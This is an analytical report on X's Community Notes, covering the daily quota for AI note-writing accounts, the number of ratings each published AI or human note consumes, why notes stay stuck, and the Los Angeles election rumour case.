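| 5% to 10% | Rises from 15 to 50 |
| 10% to 15% | Rises from 50 to 200 |
| 15% to 20% | Rises from 200 to 500 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

An account with 100 notes, of which 16 were published, 4 were rejected and 80 are stuck, has a hit rate of (16 − 4) ÷ 100, or 12%. For hit rates between 10% and 15%, the daily limit is 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10), so this account can submit 50 + 60, or 110 notes a day. At a hit rate of 20%, it could submit 500.

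The steep rise is deliberate. Each extra percentage point of hit rate allows seven more notes a day for an account in the 5% to 10% band, and 60 more for an account in the 15% to 20% band. An operator who wants volume therefore has a strong reason to hold back doubtful drafts. Human writers are not subject to this formula, and the average one would get only the minimum of five notes a day under it. Among human notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% are published and 9.0% are rejected, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%.

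The formula also rewards operators for deleting bad notes before raters reject them. A deleted note stays in the total, so an operator can't erase a bad record, but a rejected note counts against the account twice, once in the total and once as a subtraction. If the account in the example had deleted its four bad notes before raters rejected them, its hit rate would have been 16% and its limit 260.

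Several limits override the main formula. An account with three rejections among its last five verdicts drops to five notes a day, and one with eight among its last ten drops to two. A decent writer can hit these limits by bad luck. An account with 16 notes published for every four rejected would have three rejections in its last five verdicts about 6% of the time, if verdicts were independent. New writers get ten notes a day until they have submitted 20. Apart from the minimum of five, no established account may submit more than five times its daily average for the past month.

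Some evidence suggests that limits like these change behaviour. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young describes an independent bot from 2025 that wrote too many mediocre notes. Its operators added checks for sarcastic posts, notes that merely say something did not happen, and corrections too minor to matter. Young also reports that X restricted how often the bot could post because it had not yet written many good notes. The mediocre notes seem to have prompted the new checks, but the restriction gave the operators another reason to want them.

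### Whether the quota responds to scarce ratings

Miller and colleagues present the feeds and the quota as a way to conserve ratings. The formula does make AI writers more selective, but it is not clear that it would slow anyone down if ratings became scarce across the whole programme.

The calculation uses only the account's verdicts, total number of notes and recent daily output. It doesn't include how many raters are active, how many ratings they give or how many notes are waiting, so it can respond to a shortage only indirectly, through the hit rate.

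X calculates the main hit rate in two ways and uses the higher. One covers the account's last 100 notes. The other covers notes from the last 14 days, except those with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. Miller and colleagues explain that they do not want to penalise writers for covering posts that few people see. This exclusion is fair to the writers, but it removes the notes that would reveal a shortage of ratings.

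The effect is clearest if the supply of ratings falls for the account with 16 published and 4 rejected notes. This example assumes that both versions of the hit rate cover notes with the same mix of outcomes, and that the growth limit doesn't apply because the account already submits enough notes a day.

| Situation | Published | Rejected | Stuck, 10+ ratings | Stuck, under 10 | Rate over last 100 | 14-day rate | Daily limit |
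|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of ratings | 16 | 4 | 80 | 0 | 12% | 12% | 110 |
| Only stuck notes lose ratings | 16 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 12% | 20% | 500 |
| Half of every group falls below the minimum | 8 | 2 | 40 | 50 | 6% | 12% | 110 |
| The same, but all rejections remain | 8 | 4 | 40 | 48 | 4% | 7.7% | 33 |

In the second row, the account's limit more than quadruples because raters pay less attention to its unsuccessful notes, even though its writing has not improved. In the third row, the public sees half as many of its notes, but the limit stays the same.

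The last row is the exception. Because rejection takes fewer ratings than publication, a shortage of ratings may reduce publications without reducing rejections, which lowers the hit rate and tightens the limit. A shortage can also lower the hit rate if notes reach ten ratings but shrinkage keeps their scores too low. The quota therefore responds somewhat to scarce ratings, but the response is unreliable and can go in the wrong direction.

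Notes left out of the 14-day rate can take up a lot of raters' time in total. One defence of leaving them out is that each takes little, since a note with two ratings has used only two people's time. But an account that submitted 200 obscure notes a day, with six ratings each and no verdicts, would use 1,200 ratings a day without lowering its 14-day rate. Enough of these notes would sharply lower its rate over the last 100 notes, but X uses whichever rate is higher.

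The limits also apply to each account, and one operator can run several. Li and Bakker did so on a small scale, and a bug once let two of their accounts write on the same post. The Community Writer uses several accounts. Miller and colleagues say this lets them test new features without disrupting the main service. In June it submitted notes on about 1,430 posts a day, almost three times the limit for a single account.

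X's developer documentation also lists a limit of 250 note-submission requests a day, half the maximum quota. If that limit applies to each account and was in force in June, the Community Writer would have needed six accounts. DiResta counted six in the autumn, though the match could be a coincidence.

Nineteen AI accounts were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote their paper. If all of them earned the maximum daily limit, they could submit 9,500 notes a day, nearly three times the daily rate for all human and AI writers on X in June. They are unlikely to reach that maximum, because good opportunities run out and a hit rate of 20% is hard to sustain. But even with limits on each account, output has grown quickly, from about 8,000 notes by all AI writers in February to about 40,000 by the Community Writer alone in June.

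The algorithm best supports reading the quota as a control on each account's quality that limits the total number of notes only as a side effect. The Community Writer may adapt better to a shortage of ratings. If the shortage led to fewer published notes, retraining its post-prediction model on those results would make it pass fewer posts. But the team would have to choose to retrain it, and no rule obliges other operators to do the same.

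### An independent bot that mostly declines

The Community Writer's filters are mostly designed to predict which notes raters will approve. An operator can also filter notes by the strength of their evidence, which will not always select the same ones.

Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot that covers only US politicians, federal policy and elections. A cheap language model first removes posts on other subjects, which eliminates most posts. The bot then looks for a published fact-check or a primary source, such as government data or a congressional record. If it finds a fact-check that is related but does not address the post's claim, it writes nothing.

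The remaining posts go to a stronger model, which can also decline if the case is not conclusive. The last check catches invented links, which were a problem in an earlier version. The bot may cite only addresses returned by a real search, so the software discards any draft in which the model has typed a web address itself.

Mahadevan chose political misinformation because it seemed neglected, and expects a low helpfulness rating as a result. Under X's rules, a low rating would limit the bot even if every note were accurate. The bot was still in its test phase, but an admitted account with a hit rate of 3% could submit nine notes a day and would see only the Small feed. If 27.3% of that feed were about US politics, as in the posts that Mahadevan sorted, the bot would have about 117 relevant posts a day to choose from, many of them opinions that it could not check.

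## How many ratings each published note costs

A bot that declines most posts and a program that submits 1,400 notes a day can both use raters' time efficiently, depending on how many published notes result from the ratings. One way to compare writers is to count the ratings volunteers give to a writer's notes per note that X publishes. By this measure, AI notes need about a third as many ratings as human notes, or fewer. The counts are sound, but much of the gap seems to come from which posts the notes are on and how long the notes are shown to raters.

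### The R Street Institute's count

Spence Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, published in June 2026, used X's public data from September 2025 to 23 March 2026. It covers 423,915 notes and 35.5 million ratings. The data include how each account enrolled, so Purnell could separate the notes of the 24 active AI accounts and treat the rest as human-written.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
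| Proposed | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Published | 5,673 (18.0%) | 35,118 (8.9%) |
| Rejected | 718 (2.3%) | 16,130 (4.1%) |
| Ratings received | 1,724,015 | 31,895,441 |
| Ratings per note | 54.8 | 81.3 |
| Ratings per published note | 304 | 908 |

The last row divides all the ratings a group received, including those on rejected and stuck notes, by the number of notes published. The same figure comes from

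ratings per published note = ratings per note ÷ share of notes published

which is 54.8 ÷ 0.180 for AI notes and 81.3 ÷ 0.0895 for human ones. So the AI notes have two advantages that multiply. X published them twice as often, and each drew about a third fewer ratings.

The R Street Institute also credits AI notes with wasting fewer ratings on notes that raters reject. Rejected notes did take up fewer ratings, about 7 for every published AI note and 31 for every published human note, but this difference explains only 24 of the 604 ratings separating the two totals.

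Purnell assumes that each rating takes 1.5 minutes, including reading the post, checking the note and its sources, and ticking reasons. At that rate, a published AI note takes 7.6 hours of volunteers' time and a published human note takes 22.7. The real time per rating could be quite different, but the ratio would stay the same as long as both kinds of note take equally long to judge. AI notes may take longer, because they have more text (a median of 363 characters against 245 for human notes) and cite more links (an average of 2.2 against 1.4). If rating time rises in proportion to length, the AI notes' threefold advantage shrinks to about twofold.

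The average also includes operators whose notes vary widely in quality. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that in the first two months, raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human notes, with large differences between bots. Over the longer period the R Street Institute studied, the busiest AI accounts all did well. Two AI accounts did worse than the average human writer, but together they wrote only 318 notes, about 1% of the AI total.

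### Ratings that called a note unnecessary

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need one. The R Street Institute counted 277,282 ratings with this complaint. At 1.5 minutes each, these ratings took about 6,900 hours.

Many of the AI notes that raters rejected were accurate but missed the point of the post. One gave the origin of a meme character when the post was a pop-culture joke. Another established that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there. A third traced the source of a viral clip that was plainly entertainment.

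Raters marked AI and human notes "not needed" at almost the same rate, in 16.1% of ratings on AI notes and, as the study's percentages imply, 15.0% of ratings on human notes. The human share comes to some 4.8 million ratings and 119,000 hours. Raters who disliked a note ticked "not needed" more often when it was AI-written (50.6% against 42.4%), but they disliked AI notes less often. For each published note, raters gave about 49 "not needed" ratings to AI notes and 136 to human notes.

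The 6,900 hours should also not all be counted as waste. Rejected AI notes received only 40,642 ratings, so at least 85% of the "not needed" ratings were on notes that X published or that remained stuck. Some came from a minority who objected to a note that most other raters approved. The hours measure individual objections, although the R Street Institute describes them as time spent on notes that the community considered unwarranted.

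In another respect, the estimate is too lenient. Ratings on a stuck note also produce nothing the public sees, even if every rater liked the note, but the R Street Institute leaves them out when it calculates the net value of AI writing. It values each AI note at 20 minutes to two hours of a professional editor's time, at $55.11 an hour, and subtracts only the "not needed" ratings, at $15 an hour. The result is a net value of between about $470,000 and $3.4 million for the seven months.

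The calculation counts all 31,464 notes that AI writers proposed, though only 5,673 were published. Counting only the published notes lowers the value of the writing to between about $104,000 and $625,000. Subtracting the $103,500 for "not needed" ratings then brings the low estimate close to zero. At the same $15, all the time raters spent on AI notes would come to $646,500, which is more than the high estimate. The dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to whether AI notes are worth their ratings. The comparison with human notes is more informative, because human notes also need raters.

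### The Community Writer's share in June 2026

The other main count comes from X's own team and covers the four weeks in June when it froze the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that the software wrote 41% of proposed notes, received 22% of ratings and accounted for 52% of published notes. All other writers, mostly people but also rival AI accounts, therefore wrote 59% of the notes, received 78% of the ratings and had 48% of the published notes. From these shares,

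ratings per note, compared with other writers = (22 ÷ 41) ÷ (78 ÷ 59) = 0.41

published notes per rating, compared with other writers = (52 ÷ 22) ÷ (48 ÷ 78) = 3.8

The Community Writer's notes received about two-fifths as many ratings each as other notes, and nearly four times as many were published per rating.

The Community Writer's published notes had 55% of the views of all published notes, or about 13% more views per note than other writers got. Its efficiency therefore does not seem to come from publishing notes on posts that few people read. Publishing early helps its view count, since a note that appears sooner is shown for longer.

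Miller and colleagues also calculate the chance that a given rating goes to a note that X publishes. It is 29% for the Community Writer and 17% for notes by X's "top writers". The comparison is demanding because few human writers qualify as top writers. This percentage is a different measure from ratings per published note, and the two can rank writers in opposite orders.

Suppose two writers each propose ten notes and have one published:

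| | Ratings on the published note | Ratings on each of the other nine | Ratings per published note | Share of ratings on the published note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer on popular posts | 200 | 20 | 380 | 53% |
| Writer on quieter posts | 20 | 10 | 110 | 18% |

The writer on quieter posts uses far fewer ratings per published note, but ratings of notes by the writer on popular posts are three times as likely to go to a note that is published. Extra ratings on a published note raise the number of ratings per published note, which makes a writer look worse, but they also raise the share of ratings that go to published notes, which makes it look better. The Community Writer does better than its comparison group on both measures, so its advantage doesn't depend on which one is used.

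The company produced these figures about its own software, but outsiders can check many of them because X publishes notes and ratings. The software's 52% share of published notes is close to the 55% that DiResta and the Indicator journalists counted for September, but there appears to be no outside count yet of its 22% share of ratings. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for operating costs or for the different feeds that AI writers use. Their software's lead over other AI writers is also modest. Among notes with enough ratings to be judged, the difference in publication rates was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.037).

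### Why AI notes use fewer ratings

Two other studies report enough data for the same calculation. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* found that X published 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes written between February and early May 2026. AI notes averaged 33.1 raters each and human notes 75.6, so each published note took about 235 ratings if AI wrote it and 840 if a person did. Li and Bakker compared their own AI writer with people who wrote on the same posts.

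The table divides each figure for the AI notes by the figure for the notes they were compared with:

| Period | Comparison | Ratings per note | Publication rate | Published notes per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 to March 2026 | AI notes and human notes | 0.67 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Feb to early May 2026 | AI notes and human notes | 0.44 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| June 2026 | Community Writer and all other writers | 0.41 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
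| Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | One AI writer and people on the same posts | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.3 |

The overall advantage is fairly steady in the first three rows. It came mainly from a higher publication rate in the earliest period, but by June it was mostly due to fewer ratings per note.

The advantage of AI notes almost disappears in Li and Bakker's study, which compares AI and human notes on the same posts. Their AI writer's notes took about 455 ratings per published note, and human notes took 610. That difference came entirely from the AI notes drawing fewer ratings, since X published a smaller share of them (13.1%, against 18.0% of human notes). Among the few AI and human notes that appeared within an hour of each other, and so drew similar numbers of ratings, X published 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, which gives no sign that AI notes needed fewer ratings per published note.

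When raters saw both an AI note and a human note on a post, they gave both the same rating in 71.0% of comparisons. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%. The AI writer's advantage is real, but far too small to produce three times as many published notes per rating.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the gap. People who wrote on the posts in Li and Bakker's sample had 18.0% of their notes published, about twice the rate for human notes in general. So in a comparison of all AI notes with all human notes, part of the AI writers' advantage comes from X's feeds of requested posts. Raters still do less work for each published AI note, but human writers might reduce that work just as much if they used the same feeds.

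The human category also includes notes that AI writers cannot submit. X's interface lets AI writers submit notes only on posts they consider misleading, but people marked the post as "not misleading" in 17.6% of the notes that the R Street Institute counted. If X published none of those human notes and they drew an average number of ratings, excluding them would lower the number of ratings per published human note from 908 to about 748. Some notes in the human category are also automated. CJR described an account that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, warning of deceptive sites, without going through the official AI interface, so the R Street Institute's method would class it as human.

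A note may need 15 ratings to be published and then collect another 200 because every user, including contributors, can now see it. The later ratings can still take down a bad note, but they were not needed to publish it. Counting them towards a note's total penalises writers whose notes appear on popular posts.

The size of this effect is unknown, but raters don't stop when the algorithm has enough ratings. About five are enough to reject a note, yet rejected notes in the R Street Institute's data had an average of 57 ratings if AI wrote them and 68 if people did. In June, X published about 9% of the Community Writer's notes, and these received 29% of the ratings on its notes, so published notes seem to have drawn roughly four times as many ratings on average as unpublished ones. A better measure would count only the ratings a note received before it was first published, which a researcher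 could calculate from the times of ratings and status changes in X's data.

Withdrawal has the opposite effect, because it stops failing notes from collecting more ratings. Suppose a writer proposes 100 notes. X publishes ten, which get 100 ratings each, and the other 90 get 30 each, so each published note takes 370 ratings. If the writer withdraws half of the failing notes after five ratings, the number falls to about 258. This saves raters time, although the notes are no better. The Community Writer's low share of ratings therefore reflects both how it writes and how quickly it withdraws failing notes, and another writer with access to live ratings could copy the early withdrawals.

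The R Street Institute's measure counts only the time volunteers spend rating a note, so it also leaves out the harm a bad draft can do while it waits for a verdict. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note wrongly stating that an MSNBC clip of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never published the note, but CJR reports that screenshots of it spread and that Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a tweet that has since disappeared.

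### Whether returns are diminishing

The R Street Institute found that X published 18.0% of AI notes up to March 2026. In June, the Community Writer had a note published on 9.1% of the posts for which it submitted one, and DiResta and the Indicator journalists also arrived at about 9%. The monthly number of AI notes grew about fivefold between February and June.

Taken at face value, these figures show steeply diminishing returns. In February, X published 19.4% of 8,109 AI notes, or about 1,570. In June, it published about 3,640 of the roughly 40,000 notes submitted by the Community Writer. About 32,000 more submissions therefore yielded roughly 2,060 more published notes, a rate of 6.5%, which is a third of February's.

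But the two rates are defined differently. June's 9% counts notes that the software withdrew in its total, and it is unclear to what extent the 18% does. Withdrawals alone would explain the gap only if the Community Writer withdrew about half of the notes it submits. The June figure also counts posts instead of notes. A post with one published note and one failed note counts as a success, so the rate per note may be slightly lower than 9.1%, which would widen the gap.

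The share of AI notes that X publishes probably fell, from 18.0% in the R Street Institute's study to 14.1% in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* for the later period. The drop is probably not due to a change in definitions, because the two studies report nearly the same rate for human notes, 8.9% and 9.0%. AI writers were expanding quickly at the time. They wrote 13.9% of published notes over the R Street Institute's whole period, but about half by May, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

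The further fall to 9% is harder to interpret because the rate for everyone else appears to be lower in the June data too. If the Community Writer had 9.1% of its notes published, the shares Miller and colleagues report imply a rate of about 5.8% for all other writers, most of whom are people. Either their counting method gives lower rates for everyone, or X was publishing a smaller share of notes in June. Either way, the Community Writer's rate was still about 1.6 times that of other writers, the same advantage AI notes had in the spring.

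There is some reason to suspect a real decline. In the R Street Institute's data, the verdict success rate of human notes (the share published out of all those published or rejected) was 68.5%. The rates that Miller and colleagues give for human notes imply only about 54%. A shortage of ratings could cause this difference, since it holds back publications more than rejections. AI writers could also cause it if they reached the easiest posts first and left the disputed ones to people. But the two studies may have counted differently, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

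The share of notes that get published has probably fallen, but less than the raw figures suggest. If the June count understates everyone's rate by the same proportion, the Community Writer's 9.1% is equivalent to about 14% on the earlier scale. Each note submitted since February would then have had about a 13% chance of being published, which is twice the estimate from the raw figures but still below February's 19.4%.

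At least until the spring, the number of ratings per published AI note fell, from 304 in the R Street Institute's period to about 235 in the overlapping period from February to early May, even though X was publishing a smaller share of AI notes. The average AI note drew 33 ratings instead of 55, which more than made up for its lower chance of being published. Part of that drop may be because newer notes had less time to collect ratings.

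Ratings per note can fall because weak notes now fail after a handful of ratings, which saves raters effort. They can also fall because good notes drop out before enough people see them. In that case, the number of ratings per published note can look just as low even though publishable notes are lost.

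## Whether stuck notes lack ratings or lack agreement

Stuck notes have two common explanations. The R Street Institute writes that the vast majority of notes never receive enough ratings for a verdict. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*, notes are labeled "Needs More Ratings" when raters who disagree on an issue can't reach a consensus. More rating would get many of these notes published if the first explanation is right, but if the second is, even doubling the hours X's volunteers put in would get few published.

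About half of stuck notes lack ratings, and the rest lack agreement among raters. In June 2026, 54% of stuck notes had fewer than ten ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be published, and the other 46% had at least that many but were still not published.

### What more ratings can fix

A note can lack ratings because few people saw the post, or because people saw the note and chose not to rate it. A note with plenty of ratings can still fail because its raters split by viewpoint. More ratings would help a note whose only problem is that few people saw it, and might help a good note that raters skipped, for instance because the claim was hard to check. But because of how the scoring formula works, more ratings do nothing for a note that divides its raters.

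Take the earlier invented example again, with a global average of 0.2 and raters at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale. If we leave out the penalties on large values, the model explains the two ends' approval rates like this:

approval at +1 = 0.2 + quality + viewpoint

approval at −1 = 0.2 + quality − viewpoint

Adding the two lines cancels the viewpoint term, so

quality score = average of the two approval rates − 0.2

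The note therefore needs an average approval of 60% to reach the 0.40 threshold. Under the 2022 threshold of −0.08, raters reject it only if the average is 12% or lower. Between those averages, the note is stuck whether it has 20 ratings or 20,000.

| Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Quality score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.55 | Published |
| 100% | 0% | 0.30 | Stuck, because the two ends disagree |
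| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | Stuck, because neither end is keen |
| 100% | No ratings | About 0.13 | Stuck, because one end is missing |

A note that splits raters along political lines can thus get the same score as a note that neither side likes much. A stuck note with 50 ratings may be an accurate correction that one side refuses to accept, or it may be mediocre, in which case the public loses little by not seeing it.

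The note in the last row, by contrast, does lack ratings. It already has 40, but they all come from people at +1, and it needs some from people at −1. With ratings from only one end, the model attributes most of the approval to viewpoint, so the score stays near 0.13 however many more people at +1 approve. Adding two approvals from −1 to the existing 40 is enough to lift the score above 0.40. The R Street Institute similarly warns that one-sided support doesn't mean the other side disliked a note, since the other side may never have rated it.

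### How common each cause is

Miller and colleagues give two reasons for the low counts behind the 54%. Contributors can write notes on posts that few people see, and they can choose not to rate notes they don't find helpful. It is unclear how much of the 54% each reason explains. As the R Street Institute points out, X's public notes data contain no engagement figures for the posts, so a researcher can't tell from the data alone whether a note with four ratings was seen by ten raters or a thousand.

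Most of these notes had been up for longer than notes usually take to reach a verdict. In the R Street Institute's data, about 75% of the notes that reached a verdict did so within 15 hours, and 90% within 45 hours. Miller and colleagues checked the June notes on 30 June, when only those from the last two days or so were less than 45 hours old. Their count also leaves out deleted notes, many of which the Community Writer had withdrawn after a handful of ratings. Including them would presumably push the share with fewer than ten ratings above 54%.

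The best evidence for the disagreement view comes from notes that did get attention. Miller and colleagues report that, among human notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were published and 9.0% were rejected, which leaves 80.6% stuck.

Some of these notes could never have been published, however much raters liked them. Contributors can write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear under posts (Wack and Warren 2026, *Fact-check?*). Twitter stopped giving these notes any status in March 2022, after finding that raters often thought the post didn't need a note. It later resumed, but these notes still can't receive the status "helpful". X says that it plans to change this. For now, the label "Needs More Ratings" is wrong for these notes.

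They made up 17.6%, or about 69,000, of the human notes in the R Street Institute's count. If raters rejected hardly any of them, they account for more than a fifth of the roughly 312,000 human notes that were stuck. Removing the same share from the June figures still leaves about three quarters of the well-rated human notes stuck, so the rule explains only part of the problem.

Wack and Warren also provide some indirect evidence on visibility. They sampled requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true, and checked which of the 29,294 posts had notes. Contributors had written at least one note on 4,565 posts, but only 968 had a published note. Posts with only unpublished notes made up 12.3% of the sample and had 28.3% of the likes, while posts with a published note made up 3.3% and had 5.3%. Posts with only unpublished notes therefore had about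 40% more likes on average than posts with a published note.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most notes fail because nobody sees the post. But a few viral posts can dominate an average, and a published note tends to slow a post's spread, which would lower its likes. Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and some of the popular posts may have had only those. The sample also includes only posts that drew at least one question to Grok, so it leaves out the obscure posts where low visibility matters most.

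### Enough ratings in the wrong places

Even for the notes with too few ratings, volunteers' total effort may not be the limit. In the seven months the R Street Institute studied, about 334,000 human and AI notes were stuck. If 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings, as in June, about 180,000 notes were in that group. Giving each of those ten more ratings would have taken 1.8 million ratings, or about 5% of the 33.6 million that volunteers gave to all notes in the period.

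If the 69,000 notes that could never be published drew an average number of ratings each, they took up about 5.6 million ratings, three times the number needed to give each neglected note ten more. Those ratings were not all wasted, because X shows these notes to other raters as extra information, and the notes may persuade raters that a post needs no correction.

This suggests that the shortage has more to do with how ratings are spread across notes than with how many there are. It may still be hard to fix, because ten ratings is a minimum, some notes need many more, and X cannot order volunteers to rate obscure posts.

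The speed of verdicts also gives little sign of a worsening shortage. The R Street Institute found that the median time to a verdict fell from about 7.5 hours at the start of its study to about five by early 2026, while AI writers were adding thousands of notes a month. If raters were falling behind, we would expect the median to rise. However, it covers only notes that reached a verdict, so it would miss a growing number that never did. The latest notes also had less time to receive a slow verdict, which makes the final months look faster than they were.

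### The projection of 6,193 more published notes

The R Street Institute argues that the queue holds a great deal of unrealised value. It divides stuck AI notes by whether they have the label FIRM_REJECT, which it describes as a filter for notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint. It classes the 7,040 notes without the label, about 31% of the roughly 22,500 stuck AI notes, as "genuinely under-reviewed". On this reading, the other 69% are blocked because their support is one-sided.

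The R Street Institute explains the label in two incompatible ways. It says in its introduction that raters from the other side could still rescue a blocked note, but when it counts these notes, it says more ratings could not rescue them. The first account fits better with the algorithm, which recalculates scores as ratings arrive. It is also unclear how many of the blocked notes divided raters by viewpoint and how many just had low scores, which can happen without a political split. The 69% is therefore a shaky estimate of how many notes fail because of polarisation.

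A bigger problem with the R Street Institute's projection is that it takes each AI writer's success rate on notes that reached a verdict and applies it to that writer's under-reviewed notes. Across all AI writers, 5,673 of the 6,391 notes with a verdict were published, or 88.8%. Applying the rates writer by writer gives 6,193 more published notes, which would more than double the AI total. The R Street Institute calls this projection conservative.

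But the verdict success rate leaves out notes that raters looked at without reaching a verdict, which are the majority. Suppose a writer has 100 notes with plenty of ratings, of which 26 were published, 3 were rejected and 71 are stuck. The verdict success rate is 26 ÷ 29, or about 90%. If the writer has another 100 notes that nobody has rated, the same method predicts that about 90 would be published. We should expect about 26, because only 26 of the first 100 were published.

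The actual figures are close to this example. Outside the under-reviewed group, AI writers had 5,673 published notes, 718 rejected ones and about 15,460 that the R Street Institute classes as blocked, so 26% were published. At that rate, the 7,040 under-reviewed notes would add about 1,830 published notes, less than a third of the projection.

Even the yield of 1,830 depends on the notes raters neglected being as good as the ones they rated. Suppose half of the 7,040 were on posts that few people saw, and would succeed as often as other AI notes. Suppose raters saw the other half but skipped them because they seemed pointless, and those would succeed only a quarter as often. The yield would then be about 1,140.

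| Assumption about the 7,040 notes | Share published | More published notes |
|---|---|---|
| All reach a verdict, at each writer's usual success rate (R Street Institute) | 88% | 6,193 |
| They do as well as other AI notes | 26% | 1,830 |
| Half do as well, and half do a quarter as well | 16% | 1,140 |
| All do half as well | 13% | 910 |

The lower estimates don't depend on what FIRM_REJECT means. In Li and Bakker's field test, 18.7% of AI notes with at least ten ratings were published, as were 27.9% of those with at least 30. Those rates would give about 1,320 and 1,960 more published notes.

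The R Street Institute adds that the same logic applies to human writers. But the method would be even less accurate for them, because their verdict success rate in June was about 54%, five times the 10.4% publication rate among notes with enough ratings or a verdict.

Rating the neglected AI notes could still be worthwhile. If each of the 7,040 notes drew 55 ratings, the average for AI notes, the total would be about 386,000. If 1,830 of them were published, that would be 211 ratings per published note, better than the 304 for AI notes so far. If 910 were published, it would be 424, worse than 304 but still less than half the figure for human notes. Rating these notes could therefore produce more published notes per rating than AI notes have so far, but nowhere near twice as many.

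### A false claim that raters could not agree on

A June 2026 rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary was easy to check, but raters had a political stake in it. Posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update of the count. It looked that way because the Associated Press's automated feed added votes for one group of candidates 60 seconds before it added votes for the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either of the main rivals. The county's records showed this, and a federal prosecutor appointed under Trump reviewed them and called the claim false.

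DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, looked at 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumour, citing sources such as the county's results page. None had been published by 10 June, a week after the update, and by then President Trump had also spread the claim.

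Nearly all of the notes had enough ratings but no consensus, according to NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that distinguishes deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings. Of the 51 notes, 50 were stalled rather than rejected. The 13 notes written by AI bots also failed.

DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can act as a veto on a basic fact-check. In the simplified model above, if everyone at one end of the viewpoint scale approves of a note, more than 80% of raters at the other end have to disapprove to keep its score below 0.40. Such widespread disapproval is plausible for a rumour about a stolen election, but a shortage of raters from one side could also leave a note stuck. DiResta acknowledges that a note's raters depend on who saw the post, but doubts that this explains the failure, because the posts had millions of views and many people were rebutting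 the claim. Anyone with X's public ratings could determine which explanation is right by comparing approval at the two ends of the scale.

The Los Angeles case drew attention because the system failed, so it can't tell us how often this happens. The R Street Institute's figures by topic give a better idea of the general pattern, although it sorted the notes by keywords, which is imprecise:

| Topic | AI notes published | Human notes published |
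|---|---|---|
| All notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Notes on divisive topics are published less often, but many still are. The publication rate is about a third lower for political notes when people write them and about an eighth lower when AI does. The R Street Institute takes the AI writers' success as a sign that they can win agreement where people struggle to. This is supported by raters complaining less often of bias or speculation in AI notes than in human ones. But AI writers choose from posts that users have asked about, and may have picked political claims that were less disputed to begin with. The Los Angeles notes suggest that neutral wording doesn't always win agreement once one side is committed to a claim.

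### The case for withholding contested notes

Twitter built the bridging algorithm to withhold notes that only one side likes, and X does not promise on its help page to correct every false post. Majority rule might correct more political falsehoods, but it would also let the larger or better organised side publish its own claims as corrections.

The Los Angeles notes illustrate this risk. Eight of the 60 argued that the false rumour was true, and X's Collaborative Notes tool at first produced a note confirming that the misleading screenshot matched what news sites had shown. None of these notes were published either. If X had required less agreement, some of them might have been published along with the accurate ones, especially on posts whose audience already believed the rumour.

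Some evidence suggests that caution improves accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Allen and colleagues examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Twitter's survey experiments also suggest broader appeal across parties. People who distrust professional fact-checkers may accept a correction more readily if they know raters from their own side approved it. DiResta supports Community Notes as a complement to fact-checking and calls it a genuine answer to that distrust, but argues that it may settle only "whether people who disagree about it can agree on a note".

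Withholding a note can also mislead users. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), which Wack and Warren cite, labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without labels. Users who come to expect notes under false posts may take a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate. This risk could increase as the programme's reputation improves.

The case for withholding a note is persuasive when raters disagree about context or emphasis, since no official record can settle those disputes. It is weaker when they disagree about a vote count that anyone can look up. It does not justify leaving a note unpublished because only six people rated it or because nobody from the other side saw it.

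## Whether raters and filters avoid claims that are hard to check

Volunteers can skip any note, and notes on claims that are hard to check take more work to judge. If enough raters skip such notes, the programme will correct obvious falsehoods and leave believable ones uncorrected. Software that learns from raters' past choices could repeat the omission on a larger scale. There is fairly good evidence, at least on one topic, that hard-to-check claims are less likely to get a published note. There is weaker evidence that this is mainly because raters are reluctant to do the work, and nobody appears to have tested directly whether AI writers' filters add to the problem.

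### Posts about vaccines

For *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Morgan Wack, Patrick Warren and Mustafa Alam studied 2,250 posts about Covid-19 vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025. Each post had at least one proposed note calling it misleading. The researchers showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 people in the United States recruited through an online survey service. Two participants scored each post from 1 to 5 on how believable its claim was and how difficult it would be to fact-check.

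Of the posts, 155 (6.9%) had a published note. The share fell with each step in difficulty, from 9.3% of posts judged easiest to check to 5.0% of those judged hardest. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for likes, reposts and the author's number of followers.

Writers don't seem to be the cause, because posts that were harder to check had as many proposed notes as easier ones. However, the sample includes only posts that already had a note, so contributors may still write no notes on some hard claims.

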